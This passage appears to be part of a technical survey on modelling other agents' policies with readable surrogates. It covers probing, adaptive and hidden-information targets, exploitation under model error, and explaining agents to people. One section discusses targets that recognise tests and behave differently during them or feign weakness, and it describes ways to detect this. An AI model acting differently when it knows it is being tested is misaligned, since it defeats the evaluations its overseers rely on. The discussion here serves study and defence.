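Only DeepSeek improved noticeably with probes. Judging by how much Gemma's results varied when it repeated the same targets, two equally good methods would typically differ by about 0.02 on this average. GPT-5's improvement of 0.01 could therefore easily be chance. DeepSeek's is probably real, though part of it may come from a single failed run without probes. Its poker scores without probes have a standard deviation of 0.24, which is what one complete failure in 15 runs would produce, and such a failure would account for nearly all of its improvement in poker.

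Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their detailed results show that it made results worse in five. The worst case was GPT-5.4-mini in BattleSnake, where the distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32. This model often submitted probes that stayed still or did nothing, which put the target in few new situations. Other models submitted probes whose code didn't run. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that probing helps models that are strong enough to use it, but GPT-5 wrote careful probes and gained less than DeepSeek, which was weaker overall.

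The gains may be small partly because watching was already very informative. Over five rounds, the learner saw 100 games against a varied set of opponents, and probes could add at most 25. The scoring also gives little weight to rare situations, where probes are most useful, because the held-out games are against the same kind of opponents as the games the learner watched. At the crossing, learning about the battery raises agreement on the log only from 97% to 100%, even though it prevents all three collisions. A fairer test of probing would score the reconstructions in situations that ordinary opponents seldom produce.

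### Summaries, budgets and failures

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the text summaries, which described the states where the learner's code disagreed with the target, and the learner saw only those descriptions. On average, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma did worse with summaries than with the raw records. In Halite, however, all four models did best with summaries, and GPT-5's distance fell from 0.31 with probes to 0.20. DeepSeek also did better with summaries over the four games in which its code was valid, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.25 with probes. The strongest source of information therefore seems to depend on the game and the model, although Rahmani and colleagues give that description to raw records.

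The last method in the table borrows from ROTE. A language model writes five programs independently, and the method keeps the one that fits best. ROTE itself writes 30 programs and replaces the bad ones. The version tested here also used one round of games instead of five. Its poor results show that five separate attempts on little data are worse than repeated revision on more data, but we can't infer from them how a full version of ROTE would have done.

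The model's tools and reasoning effort made more difference than probing did. All twelve models used a minimal program that lets a language model run commands. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 had an average distance of 0.15 with this program and 0.12 with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. High effort in Codex reduced the distance to 0.08, which closed 83% of the initial distance. Language models can therefore recover more than the 72% reached with the minimal program.

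Many failures had little to do with understanding the target. The models that ran the most commands used up their 30 steps in 68–74% of rounds, sometimes because they repeated the same programming error. Grok 4.1 Fast submitted crashing code in 44% of its runs, and GPT-oss-120b in 23%. Every model sometimes replaced a good reconstruction with a worse one.

The results vary a lot by chance in three of the games. Gemma attempted every target five times, and Rahmani and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between targets. It was 0.85 in poker and 0.81 in BattleSnake, but 0.41 in RoboCode, 0.19 in RobotRumble and 0.07 in Halite. In Halite, the same model's distance on the same target varied about twice as much between runs as average distances varied between targets. Scores for single targets in these three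 games mean little. Averages over 15 targets are more reliable. The 95% interval for Gemma's average recovery in Halite is 56–69%, which is still too wide to rank models with similar scores.

### Playing against a target whose code you have recovered

Rahmani and colleagues next tested whether a reconstruction helps an opponent win. Five language models wrote programs to play against 20 of the targets (five from each game except poker) and revised them over five rounds after seeing the results. Each model was tested with only the rules of the game, with the reconstructed code as well, and with the target's true code. All five won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstructed code, and least often with only the rules.

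The gains were small for GPT-5, which could learn enough from playing. Seeing the true code gave it a large advantage in the first round, but this shrank as the version without the code improved. For two weaker models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the advantage lasted through all five rounds.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that models gained more from having a target's code when they had done worse against that target without it. For the true code, the correlations were between −0.41 and −0.81. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without code, so an unluckily low win rate makes the gain look larger. If the win rates with and without code were unrelated but equally variable, the correlation would be −0.71. The test also used only the five targets in each game that the learners had reconstructed best, so a typical reconstruction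 would probably help less.

### Targets that act at random or hide information

The targets in RevengeBench followed fixed programs. They did not learn from one game to the next, conceal their strategy or react to being probed. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may do all of these things.

If B sometimes acts at random, a single probe is no longer conclusive. Suppose A wants to know whether B dashes in 10% or 20% of a certain kind of encounter. A needs about 85 such encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. When Shu and colleagues made 10% of their target's actions random, their learned probes still gave the most accurate model, but the learner could practise for thousands of episodes.

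Hidden information causes a similar problem even when the target never changes. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that a poker player can't count how often an opponent bets with each hand, because the opponent's cards are often hidden. Existing methods fail to model even unchanging opponents accurately in small games with hidden information. At the crossing, if A couldn't see B's load, A could learn from the 50 near encounters only that B goes 46% of the time, and more encounters would just make that figure more precise.

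### Targets that learn

If B is learning too, the log mixes the behaviour of several policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this policy drift. Suppose B now always dashes when A is near and B is unloaded. The log has 27 yields and 3 dashes in this situation, so a tree fitted to all the data keeps predicting "yield" until A has seen 25 more dashes. If A kept only the last ten such encounters, its prediction would change after at most six dashes. But a window of ten is too short to learn about rare behaviour. If one encounter in ten has a low battery, about 35% of such windows contain no low-battery encounters.

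A can instead keep the whole log and test whether it still applies. Under the old policy, B dashed in 10% of these encounters, so the chance of three dashes in a row would be only 1 in 1,000. Seeing three in a row would be a good reason to discard the old data, unless a low battery explains all three.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes this kind of decision automatically. It keeps an estimate of how much the opponent changes and repeatedly tests for a switch in policy. If the results contradict the estimate, it doubles the estimate and starts learning again. Its regret, a measure of the reward it misses, grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$ over *K* episodes if the opponent rarely switches, and with $K^{2/3}$ if the opponent changes a lot. Over 10,000 episodes, that is 100 units of regret compared with 464, leaving out constant factors. This guarantee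 covers how well the algorithm plays and doesn't give A a readable model of B.

Prediction is harder still if B changes in response to A. Suppose A finds that B dashes when its battery is low, so A starts braking for B. B may then learn that dashing makes A stop and begin to dash on a full battery too, which would make A's previously accurate model wrong.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved that this can defeat any method of learning. They considered perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs. In some games, no learning rule lets such players predict one another, even approximately. A player has to act on a prediction to use it, and the opponent sees the action and may change its next move. In almost every period of these games, at least one player thinks there is a real chance of one action when the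 opponent is certain to take another. The result covers only some games and assumes perfect rationality. Unlike an opponent in poker, B has a reason to remain predictable at the crossing, because both robots lose from a collision.

### Targets that react to the test

Testing an agent can also teach it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. One player looks for an opening that leads the opponent into a mistake, but each time the opponent reaches the resulting position, it becomes less likely to repeat the mistake. After many practice games, the player may have a long record of wins with an opening that no longer works.

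Suppose one opponent keeps making the mistake, while another makes it for 50 games and then stops. The first 50 games look the same against both, so the player can't tell from them whether the opening will work in game 51. If the player follows a fixed rule for when to stop practising, an opponent that sees the same games can work out when practice will end and correct its mistake just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule is reliable against every opponent of this kind.

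Their solution is to stop at a time that depends partly on a private random number. To keep the risk of relying on a failed strategy below $\varepsilon$, the chance of stopping after any particular game must also be at most $\varepsilon$, so the possible stopping times have to be spread over at least $1/\varepsilon$ games. If *q* is the win rate that the player wants and $\Delta$ is how far the strategy starts above it, the number of practice games needed is about

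$$N \approx \frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}$$

up to a constant factor. If the player knew that the opponent never changed, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ could replace $1/\varepsilon$. For a target win rate of 80%, a margin of 10 points and a 5% risk, the formulas give 320 games against an opponent that may adapt and 48 against one that can't. The strategy's advantage must also last that long. If the opponent learns faster, the player has no reliable way to confirm that the strategy still works.

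Lyu and Xu study whether a strategy will win, but the same reasoning applies when A tests a prediction about B. If A always relies on its model after ten successful tests, a B that learns from the tests could change its behavior starting with the eleventh encounter. Randomizing the number of tests would make it harder for B to predict when A will start relying on the model.

A target might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Shu and colleagues assume that their target always shows its real skills and intentions. In poker, a player may instead pretend to have a weakness and wait for the opponent to exploit it. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes one protection, which is to keep track of the profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risk more than that. This works when losses are small and frequent. If a collision is as bad as 100 needless stops, A would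 have to avoid 100 needless stops before it could risk one collision.

A can also compare B's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar ordinary encounters. Suppose B normally yields 90% of the time when A is near and B is unloaded. If B treated tests like any other encounter, it would have a 35% chance of yielding in all of 10 tests, but only a 4% chance of yielding in all of 30. If B does yield in all 30, A should suspect that B recognises the tests. A could then vary its speed and timing so that the tests look more like ordinary traffic.

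## Using the surrogate to coordinate or compete

Once A has a model of B that has passed some tests, A still has to decide how to drive. Suppose A gains 1 unit by going through the crossing if B yields, loses 20 if B goes too (a milder collision than in the earlier examples), and gets 0 by waiting.

### From a prediction to an action

In a single encounter, the best response to a surrogate $\hat\pi$ is the action with the highest expected reward:

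$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{b} \hat\pi(b \mid s)\, u(a,b)$$

Here $b$ is B's action and $u(a,b)$ is A's reward. If B goes with probability $p$, A's average reward for going is $(1-p) - 20p = 1 - 21p$. A should therefore go only if $p$ is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The rule with 97% fidelity predicts that B yields whenever A is near and B is unloaded, so A goes. The rule is wrong in three of the 30 such encounters in the log, so A would earn 27 and lose 60, an average of −1.1. Other models lead to other choices in the same 30 encounters:

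| Model of B | A's choice | A's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| B yields | Go | −1.1 |
| B yields 90% of the time | Wait | 0 |
| B yields unless its battery is low | Go unless B's battery is low | 0.9 |

The first two models can have the same fidelity, since yielding is B's most likely action in both, but only the first leads to three crashes. So average fidelity alone doesn't show whether a model is useful. A needs a probability for each of B's actions, at least where a wrong choice has serious consequences.

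That probability is uncertain. B yielded in all 27 encounters where its battery was charged, but it may not always do so. A common correction adds two imaginary encounters, one where B yields and one where it goes, which gives B a 1 in 29 chance of going (3.4%). Going is then worth about 0.28 to A instead of 1, which is still better than waiting. After only 18 yields, the estimate would be 5%, and A should keep waiting. The leaves of a decision tree can supply the counts for these estimates.

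### Practising with a surrogate

Planning hundreds of steps ahead is slow, so many agents instead learn a response by practising with a surrogate. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues used a behaviour-cloned model of human players as the practice partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent that practises only with copies of itself may learn one arbitrary way of sharing the work and fail with a partner who shares it differently. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites the Overcooked study as evidence that practice with human-like partners carries over to playing with people.

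Practising with a single surrogate is also risky, because the surrogate may be wrong. Teiletche and colleagues have their agent practise with several partners, each a Python program. A language model describes different ways to play, such as always carrying onions to the pot, then turns each description into code. Another model checks recorded games to see whether each program follows its description, and an adviser model suggests corrections, for up to five attempts.

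These partners aren't fitted to observed behaviour, so they aren't surrogates of a particular agent. But the experiments do test whether code is a good way to represent a practice partner. For comparison, Teiletche and colleagues had the language model turn the same descriptions into reward functions, and trained neural networks on those rewards. The programs followed their descriptions in 66% of test episodes, compared with 43% for the networks. It took 8 seconds on average to write a program and 48 minutes to train a network. In all four environments, agents that had practised with the programs earned more reward with new partners than agents that had practised with the networks.

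However, the new partners were hand-written scripts, which may behave more like the programs than the networks. The result might differ with people or with partners that learned to play.

Teiletche and colleagues also compared their method with four others that use neural partners, and it had the highest average reward in all four environments. In Overcooked, this average conceals large differences between partners. The strongest rival there was CoMeDi, which trains partners to have incompatible habits:

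| What the new partner does | Reward with PopGen | Reward with CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Only fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 86 |

Without the third partner, CoMeDi would have averaged 88 and PopGen 47. PopGen's agent did change roles, though. It mostly served soup when its partner loaded and started the pot, and it loaded onions when its partner served.

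Agents that practised with only one or two distinct programs earned almost nothing with at least one of the new partners. When agents practised with three or more, their average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39. This suggests that A should practise with several plausible programs for B, such as the 30 that ROTE writes, rather than only the best one.

Readable code also made the partners easier to repair. In a food-gathering task, the adviser's comments led the language model to correct a program that had north and south mixed up, the kind of error nobody could find by reading a neural network's weights.

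### Choosing among prepared strategies

An agent that practises with many partners may settle on one compromise that works tolerably with all of them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number or pass. He gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess. Every Alice has her own code. If Bob doesn't know the code, a random guess loses half a point on average, so passing is better, but a Bob who always passes never earns anything.

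After each round Bob learns the true number, so he could work out the code. But when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with more and more Alices, he tended towards a fixed compromise. A method that chose among several specialist Bobs did better as the number of Alices grew.

To apply this method to Overcooked, they first train ten pairs of agents with different random bonuses, so that the pairs develop different habits. They then measure how similar two pairs, *A* and *B*, are by swapping partners:

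$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

$J$ is the average reward of two agents that play together. If each original pair earns 200 and each mixed pair earns 50, the similarity is 0.25. Ni and colleagues use an algorithm to group similar pairs, then train one specialist to work with each group.

Neural networks then predict the partner's next intention, which is one of 44 named things it could do, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. One general network learns from all the groups, and each group also has its own network. At every step, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's so far, and uses that group's specialist.

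In six of seven kitchens, this method did at least as well as a single agent trained with all ten pairs. It did so in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Ni and colleagues plot these gains but don't give exact figures. Another method, CBPR, uses a Bayesian update to pick its specialist. It chose the same action as the new partner's original teammate at least as often as Ni and colleagues' method did but earned less, so here too a high rate of agreement didn't guarantee a high reward.

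The names of the intentions contributed little to the score. Average rewards were similar with 44, 11, or 6 intentions, and only slightly lower with the six raw actions. The names are more useful to an engineer, who can check afterwards whether the agent predicted that its partner would fetch an onion or a plate, though they don't explain why the network made that prediction.

The new partners in these tests came from the same training method as the original ten pairs, with different random bonuses. A partner from another source might resemble none of the groups, but the agent would still pick the closest one. The agent also did best with a long memory of its partner's behaviour, but a long memory makes sense only when the partner's policy is fixed.

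### Writing a reply to another agent's code

If the other agent's policy is a program, a language model can read it and write a reply. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, begin with one simple program and repeatedly ask a language model for another that beats a mixture of the earlier ones. They choose the mixture so that no program found so far can beat it. After 20 rounds, they tested the final mixture against 43 hand-written players of rock-paper-scissors, in games of 1,000 throws:

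| What the language model saw | Average return | Heaviest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its opponents, one attempt | 135 | 614 |
| Descriptions of their strategies, one attempt | 130 | 67 |
| Their code, with repeated revision | 160 | 38 |

When the language model had only one attempt at writing a program, descriptions of the opponents hardly changed the average return but reduced the heaviest loss by almost 90%. Descriptions also worked better than code in this case, though code worked better when the model could revise its program.

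The opponents in the prompt were the method's own earlier programs, not the 43 test players, so these figures don't show how well a language model can reply to one particular opponent. The RevengeBench tournament comes closer to testing that.

Readability is essential to this method, because a language model could do little with a list of network weights. The replies are readable too. The best poker program estimates how likely its opponent is to fold, then calculates the expected profit from a raise. It raises only with strong hands against a player who never folds, but bluffs with any hand against one who nearly always folds, because a raise is then worth about as much as the pot. A makes the same kind of calculation at the crossing.

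Once written, such a program runs without calling the language model again. Hennes and colleagues also tested an agent that calls a language model before every throw, or 1,000 times per game. With the largest model they tried, this agent averaged 193, more than the programs, though its heaviest loss was 67.

A program can be hard to follow as a whole even when each line is readable. The best program for rock-paper-scissors combines 32 predictors and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a predictor with twice the score has 32 times the influence. Hennes and colleagues explain what the program does, but they didn't test whether readers could predict its moves.

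### Tracing the effects of one's own actions

Sometimes an action pays off only through what other agents do later. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, study a game in which one agent gives another an amount $a$ between 0 and 1. This costs the giver $ca$ and earns the recipient $ba$. The recipient then rates the giver, and future givers see the rating. If we count only the next gift $a'$ that the giver receives, giving slightly more changes its total reward $R$ by

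$$\frac{dR}{da} = -c + b\,\frac{\partial a'}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

where $s$ is the giver's rating. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, that each extra unit given raises the rating by 0.8, and that each unit of rating raises the next gift by 0.7. The result is −1 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the agent should give more. The full method also adds up effects that pass through several other agents before they return.

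To calculate these slopes, the learner fits neural networks to the other agents' rules for giving and rating, using only what it can observe. In the main test, one of the other two agents gave more when its own rating and its partner's were high, and the other never gave. The learner reached 99% of a full-cooperation benchmark, the same as when it had direct access to the other agents' policies. It reached 79% when each pair met once, and its own ratings no longer depended on what the other agents did. Two methods that learn from reward without modelling the other agents gave almost nothing, whatever the recipient's rating.

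For this purpose, a decision tree would be worse than a neural surrogate. A tree's prediction is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and the learner would calculate that generosity has no effect on others. A logistic regression is readable and has nonzero slopes, but it can represent only simple rules. The agents in this test followed fixed, smooth rules, which a neural network can fit easily, so the result may not carry over to agents that change or react abruptly.

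### Exploiting an opponent

A model that helps A work with B could also help A beat it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, trained attackers against opponents with fixed policies in four simulated contests. While each attacker learned to play, a neural network learned to imitate its opponent, and the attacker received the imitator's prediction of the next move as an extra input. In a second version, the imitator learned both to copy the opponent and to make moves that were bad for the attacker. These are the shares of 1,000 games that the attackers won:

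| Contest | Ordinary player | Earlier attack, no imitator | Imitator | Hostile imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator made a large difference in Sumo Humans, but in You Shall Not Pass the earlier attack did as well or better without one. In Sumo Ants, the attackers mostly learned to force draws. They won or drew about 80% of games, compared with 56% for the ordinary player.

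The hostile imitator is deliberately less faithful to the opponent, yet attackers that used it won more often in the first two contests, possibly because an imitator biased towards damaging moves prepares the attacker for cases where the model is wrong. A could do something similar by assuming that B goes somewhat more often than it does in the log.

These attacks can also help the defender. Bui and colleagues trained the opponents further against the attackers that used the hostile imitator. The opponents' win rate against those attackers rose from 10% to 91% in Kick And Defend and from 33% to 88% in You Shall Not Pass. They also won more often against ordinary players in three of the four contests, though only slightly more in Sumo Humans. In the fourth, Sumo Ants, their win rate fell from 44% to 33%.

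None of this required anyone to read the imitator. A readable model might be more useful to the defender, because an engineer who could see which habit an attacker exploited could change it directly.

### When the model of the opponent is wrong

Bui and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. If an opponent always plays rock during training, the attacker learns to play paper and wins every game. If the opponent then switches to scissors, the attacker loses every game.

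They also prove a limit on the harm from small errors. Let $Y^*$ be the best return that the attacker can get against the true opponent. Let $Y(\varepsilon)$ be the best return it can get against the most difficult opponent whose action probabilities differ from the true ones by a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Then

$$|Y(\varepsilon) - Y^*| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln 2}\;r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

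where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, gain or loss. This gives little reassurance in long games. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, returns can range only from −100 to 100, and the bound rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003 bits. That is roughly the difference between an opponent that makes a certain move 10% of the time and one that makes it 10.6% of the time.

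The standard remedy is to limit how far the agent departs from a safe strategy, meaning one that guarantees some return $v$ against any opponent. The agent looks for the strategy $\sigma$ that does best against its model while giving up at most $\delta$ of that guarantee:

$$\max_{\sigma}\; u(\sigma, \hat\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi} u(\sigma, \pi) \ge v - \delta$$

Suppose A's model predicts that an opponent plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Playing at random is safe, with a guarantee of 0. The table compares four strategies:

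| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Reward if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Best response to the model | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | −1 |
| Best response in a quarter of games, otherwise random | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Best strategy with $\delta$ = 0.25 | 33% | 58% | 8% | 0.20 | −0.25 |

The last strategy earns twice as much as the simple mixture for the same risk because it plays paper more often, mostly in place of scissors, which does badly against this opponent. A related method, the restricted Nash response, plans against an opponent that follows the model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays as well as it can. With either method, A has to decide how much to trust its model. It can reasonably accept a larger $\delta$ after the model has passed more tests.

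The poker experiments of Hennes and colleagues show what an agent can gain and lose by departing from a safe strategy. They compared a language model's programs with CFR+, which is very close to unbeatable, in games of 100 hands against three opponents, one of which was CFR+ itself. CFR+ made an average profit of 39.8 and lost to none of them. The best version of the programs averaged 49.3 but lost 4.4 to CFR+. It made 110 from a player who always calls, compared with 62 for CFR+, but only 42 from a player who folds whenever possible, compared with 57 for CFR+.

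Waiting is the safe strategy at the crossing. Randomly mixing going and waiting would achieve little, because A could go in only 2.5% of encounters if it wanted to risk an average loss of no more than 0.5 per encounter. A better hedge would be a milder action, such as approaching slowly enough to stop in time. Suppose this earns A 0.6 if B yields and loses it 1 if B goes. With a 10% chance that B goes, the slow approach earns 0.44 on average, while waiting earns nothing. The slow approach is A's best choice whenever that chance is between about 2% and 37%, so A can use it even with a rough estimate of what B will do.

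## Helping people understand an AI agent

Robot A only needs to predict B, while the engineer who maintains B also wants to know why it braked at the crossing. A full decision tree may be too large for the engineer to follow. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to drones had about 1,800 leaves. But each decision uses only one path from the root to a leaf, and that path may be short enough to explain.

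### From a path to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, turn such paths into ordinary sentences:

1. They fit a decision tree to the target agent's actions, using DAgger.
2. For each decision that a user asks about, they follow the tree from root to leaf and list the conditions on the way.
3. They give a language model this list and the agent's action, along with a description of the environment and three worked examples, and ask it why the agent acted as it did.

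At the crossing, the list might be "A is near, B is unloaded, the battery is not low" and the action might be "yield". The language model could then write that B stopped because A was close and B had nothing urgent to deliver.

The words "nothing urgent" are a guess, because a tree contains conditions and actions but no purposes. The language model also has to decide which conditions to mention. In the main test environment, a medic and an engineer search 20 rooms for victims, some of whom are under rubble. One worked example lists 32 conditions, 29 of which only state that something is absent, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 0)". The human expert who explained this example picked out one room with rubble and suggested that the engineer was heading there to remove it.

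The path helps mainly by correcting the language model's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues wrote agents that followed one of three strategies: rescue victims as soon as they find them, search every room first, or move in a fixed pattern. GPT-4 then explained the agents' moves using the path, a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or no information about its past behaviour. When a search-first agent made a move that a rescue-first agent would also have made, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of explanations with the path, but in none with the sample or with no information. Without the path, it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. Each figure comes from only 20 explanations, but the difference is very large.

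*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, measured how often the explanations contained invented facts or reasoning. With the path, the rate was 0–15%, depending on the strategy and the situation. With no information about past behaviour, it was 12–60%. For the agent that moved in a fixed pattern, the rates were 5% with the path, 30% with no information and 57% with recorded samples, so GPT-4 was less reliable with the samples than with no information.

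Users can also ask follow-up questions. In an example from *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a medic heads for an unexplored room, and the user asks why it didn't consider a victim in another room. GPT-4 replies that the decision path doesn't include the victim, so the medic either didn't observe the victim or didn't take the victim into account.

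This inference is risky because the agent may respond to a condition that is missing from the path. If the engineer asked about B's battery, which is the most important question about B, and the system used the pruned, three-leaf tree, the language model would fluently but wrongly answer that B ignores its battery.

The trees in the 2025 version matched the search-and-rescue agents in 83–100% of steps, but matched an agent playing Pacman in only 78% and one that walks to a red ball in 75%. The system therefore explains a decision only if the tree and the agent choose the same action. This prevents it from explaining an action the agent didn't take, but it also leaves out every decision the tree got wrong. At the crossing, it would explain the 97 ordinary encounters but not B's three dashes.

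### Two ways to test understanding

A natural way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the agent will do. Researchers call this simulatability and test it in two ways. In the same-case test, a person sees the agent's situation and an explanation of its policy, then predicts its action. In the changed-case test, the person sees what the agent did in one case and why, then predicts what it would do if something in that case were different.

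The same-case test doesn't work for an explanation of a single decision, because an explanation such as "B yielded because A was near" gives away the answer. The changed-case test avoids this problem, but its result depends on which changes the researchers choose. Suppose the explanation is that B yielded because A was near and B was unloaded. A reader can correctly predict that B would have gone ahead if it had been carrying a load, but would wrongly predict that B would still have yielded if its battery had been low, which the explanation doesn't mention.

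It is also possible to understand an agent's reasons without predicting its actions well, and vice versa. For the agents that moved in a fixed pattern, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 80% of cases with the path but predicted the next move in only 40%, because the path covers only the current decision. With recorded samples, it identified the strategy in 5% of cases and predicted the next move in 65%, because it detected the agent's tendency to move north and south but not the reason for it.

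### The search-and-rescue study

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent and predicted its next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the path, GPT-4 given recorded samples, a template that put the path into words, or a human expert.

The results are hard to interpret because the paper gives odds ratios instead of the share of correct predictions. According to its appendix, the odds of a correct prediction with a path-based explanation were 14 times as high as with no explanation, 18 times as high as with a sample-based one and 4 times as high as with the template. An odds ratio of 14 could mean that the share of correct predictions rose from 50% to 93%, or from 20% to 78%.

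The main text gives the same three ratios but assigns them to different comparisons, with 14 for samples, 18 for the template and 4 for no explanation. In both versions, path-based explanations helped a lot and sample-based ones didn't help, but the versions lead to different conclusions about the template. If the appendix is right, people predicted much better with the template than with no explanation, so the path itself provides much of the benefit. If the main text is right, the template made their predictions worse, and the language model's rewording is essential. Part of the gain over no explanation may also come from having a second try at the same case.

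Zhang and colleagues also report that people did as well with path-based explanations as with the expert's. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 16 pairs of predictions in which one kind of explanation led to a correct answer and the other didn't. The reported p-value (0.455) corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been statistically significant.

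### Why liking an explanation isn't enough

The same participants rated the sample-based explanations about as helpful as the path-based ones, although the sample-based ones hadn't improved their predictions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy. They still rated it at least as highly as the path-based one, because it could have been true of some other agent.

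Ratings also varied between studies. In the 2023 study, 40 people preferred path-based explanations to sample-based ones, but they didn't favor the expert's explanations over the path-based ones or over calling it a tie. Participants in the 2025 study clearly preferred the expert's. Invented content didn't consistently make people like an explanation less in either study.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect invented content. In the 2025 study, participants were not significantly more likely to mark incorrect explanations as wrong than correct ones. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 0.3 to 10, so people may still be fairly good at it. Even so, relying on users to catch errors would be unwise when nobody has shown that they can.

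Ratings of the follow-up questions have a similar weakness. In two studies, with five and ten people, participants found the chat helpful mainly when the agent surprised them by searching first. Nobody tested whether the chat helped them predict what the agent would do.

### Trees, text and programs

The form of an explanation matters too. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car on a motorway and predicted its next actions. Participants made four predictions without an explanation, then repeated them with the car's policy shown in one of four forms: a decision tree, ordinary text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a program of if-else statements.

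Besides counting correct answers, Tambwekar and colleagues calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Subscript 1 marks the round without an explanation, and subscript 2 marks the round with one. An explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers lowers the score.

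People with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the ordinary text, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. People with the program also scored higher than people with the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

The best form also depended on the reader. People with little computer science experience scored better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. So B's tree may suit an engineer better, while a warehouse worker who has to walk past B may prefer the text and predict B better with it.

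Tambwekar and colleagues also varied the introductory video. Half the participants saw the car reach the finish line and half saw it crash, although the same policy drove the car in both videos. Those who saw it succeed had a better attitude towards it but were no better at predicting its behavior.

In this study, the tree was the car's actual policy, so the results show which form of explanation people can use when the explanation is exactly right. They don't cover the errors a surrogate makes when it approximates a policy.

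Reading an explanation also takes attention away from any work people are doing at the same time. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI teammate in Minecraft. Explanations of the teammate's policy made people more aware of what it was doing. Novices worked better with the explanations, though these could also overload them, while experts did worse with them than without them. Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations distracted experts more than it helped them. So an explanation that helps an engineer review B's log in the evening might slow down an experienced worker sharing an aisle with B.

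### When the target is a language model

No small tree can capture the general behaviour of a language model, which takes free text as input and can write almost anything in response. A language model can generate an explanation of its own behaviour, but it produces this like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches what the model does. Modellers choose a surrogate, by contrast, because it matches the target's recorded actions. Researchers can test both by checking whether they help someone predict the target's behaviour.

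Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, first without and then with the explanation. The similar questions came from the same datasets and differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

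$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

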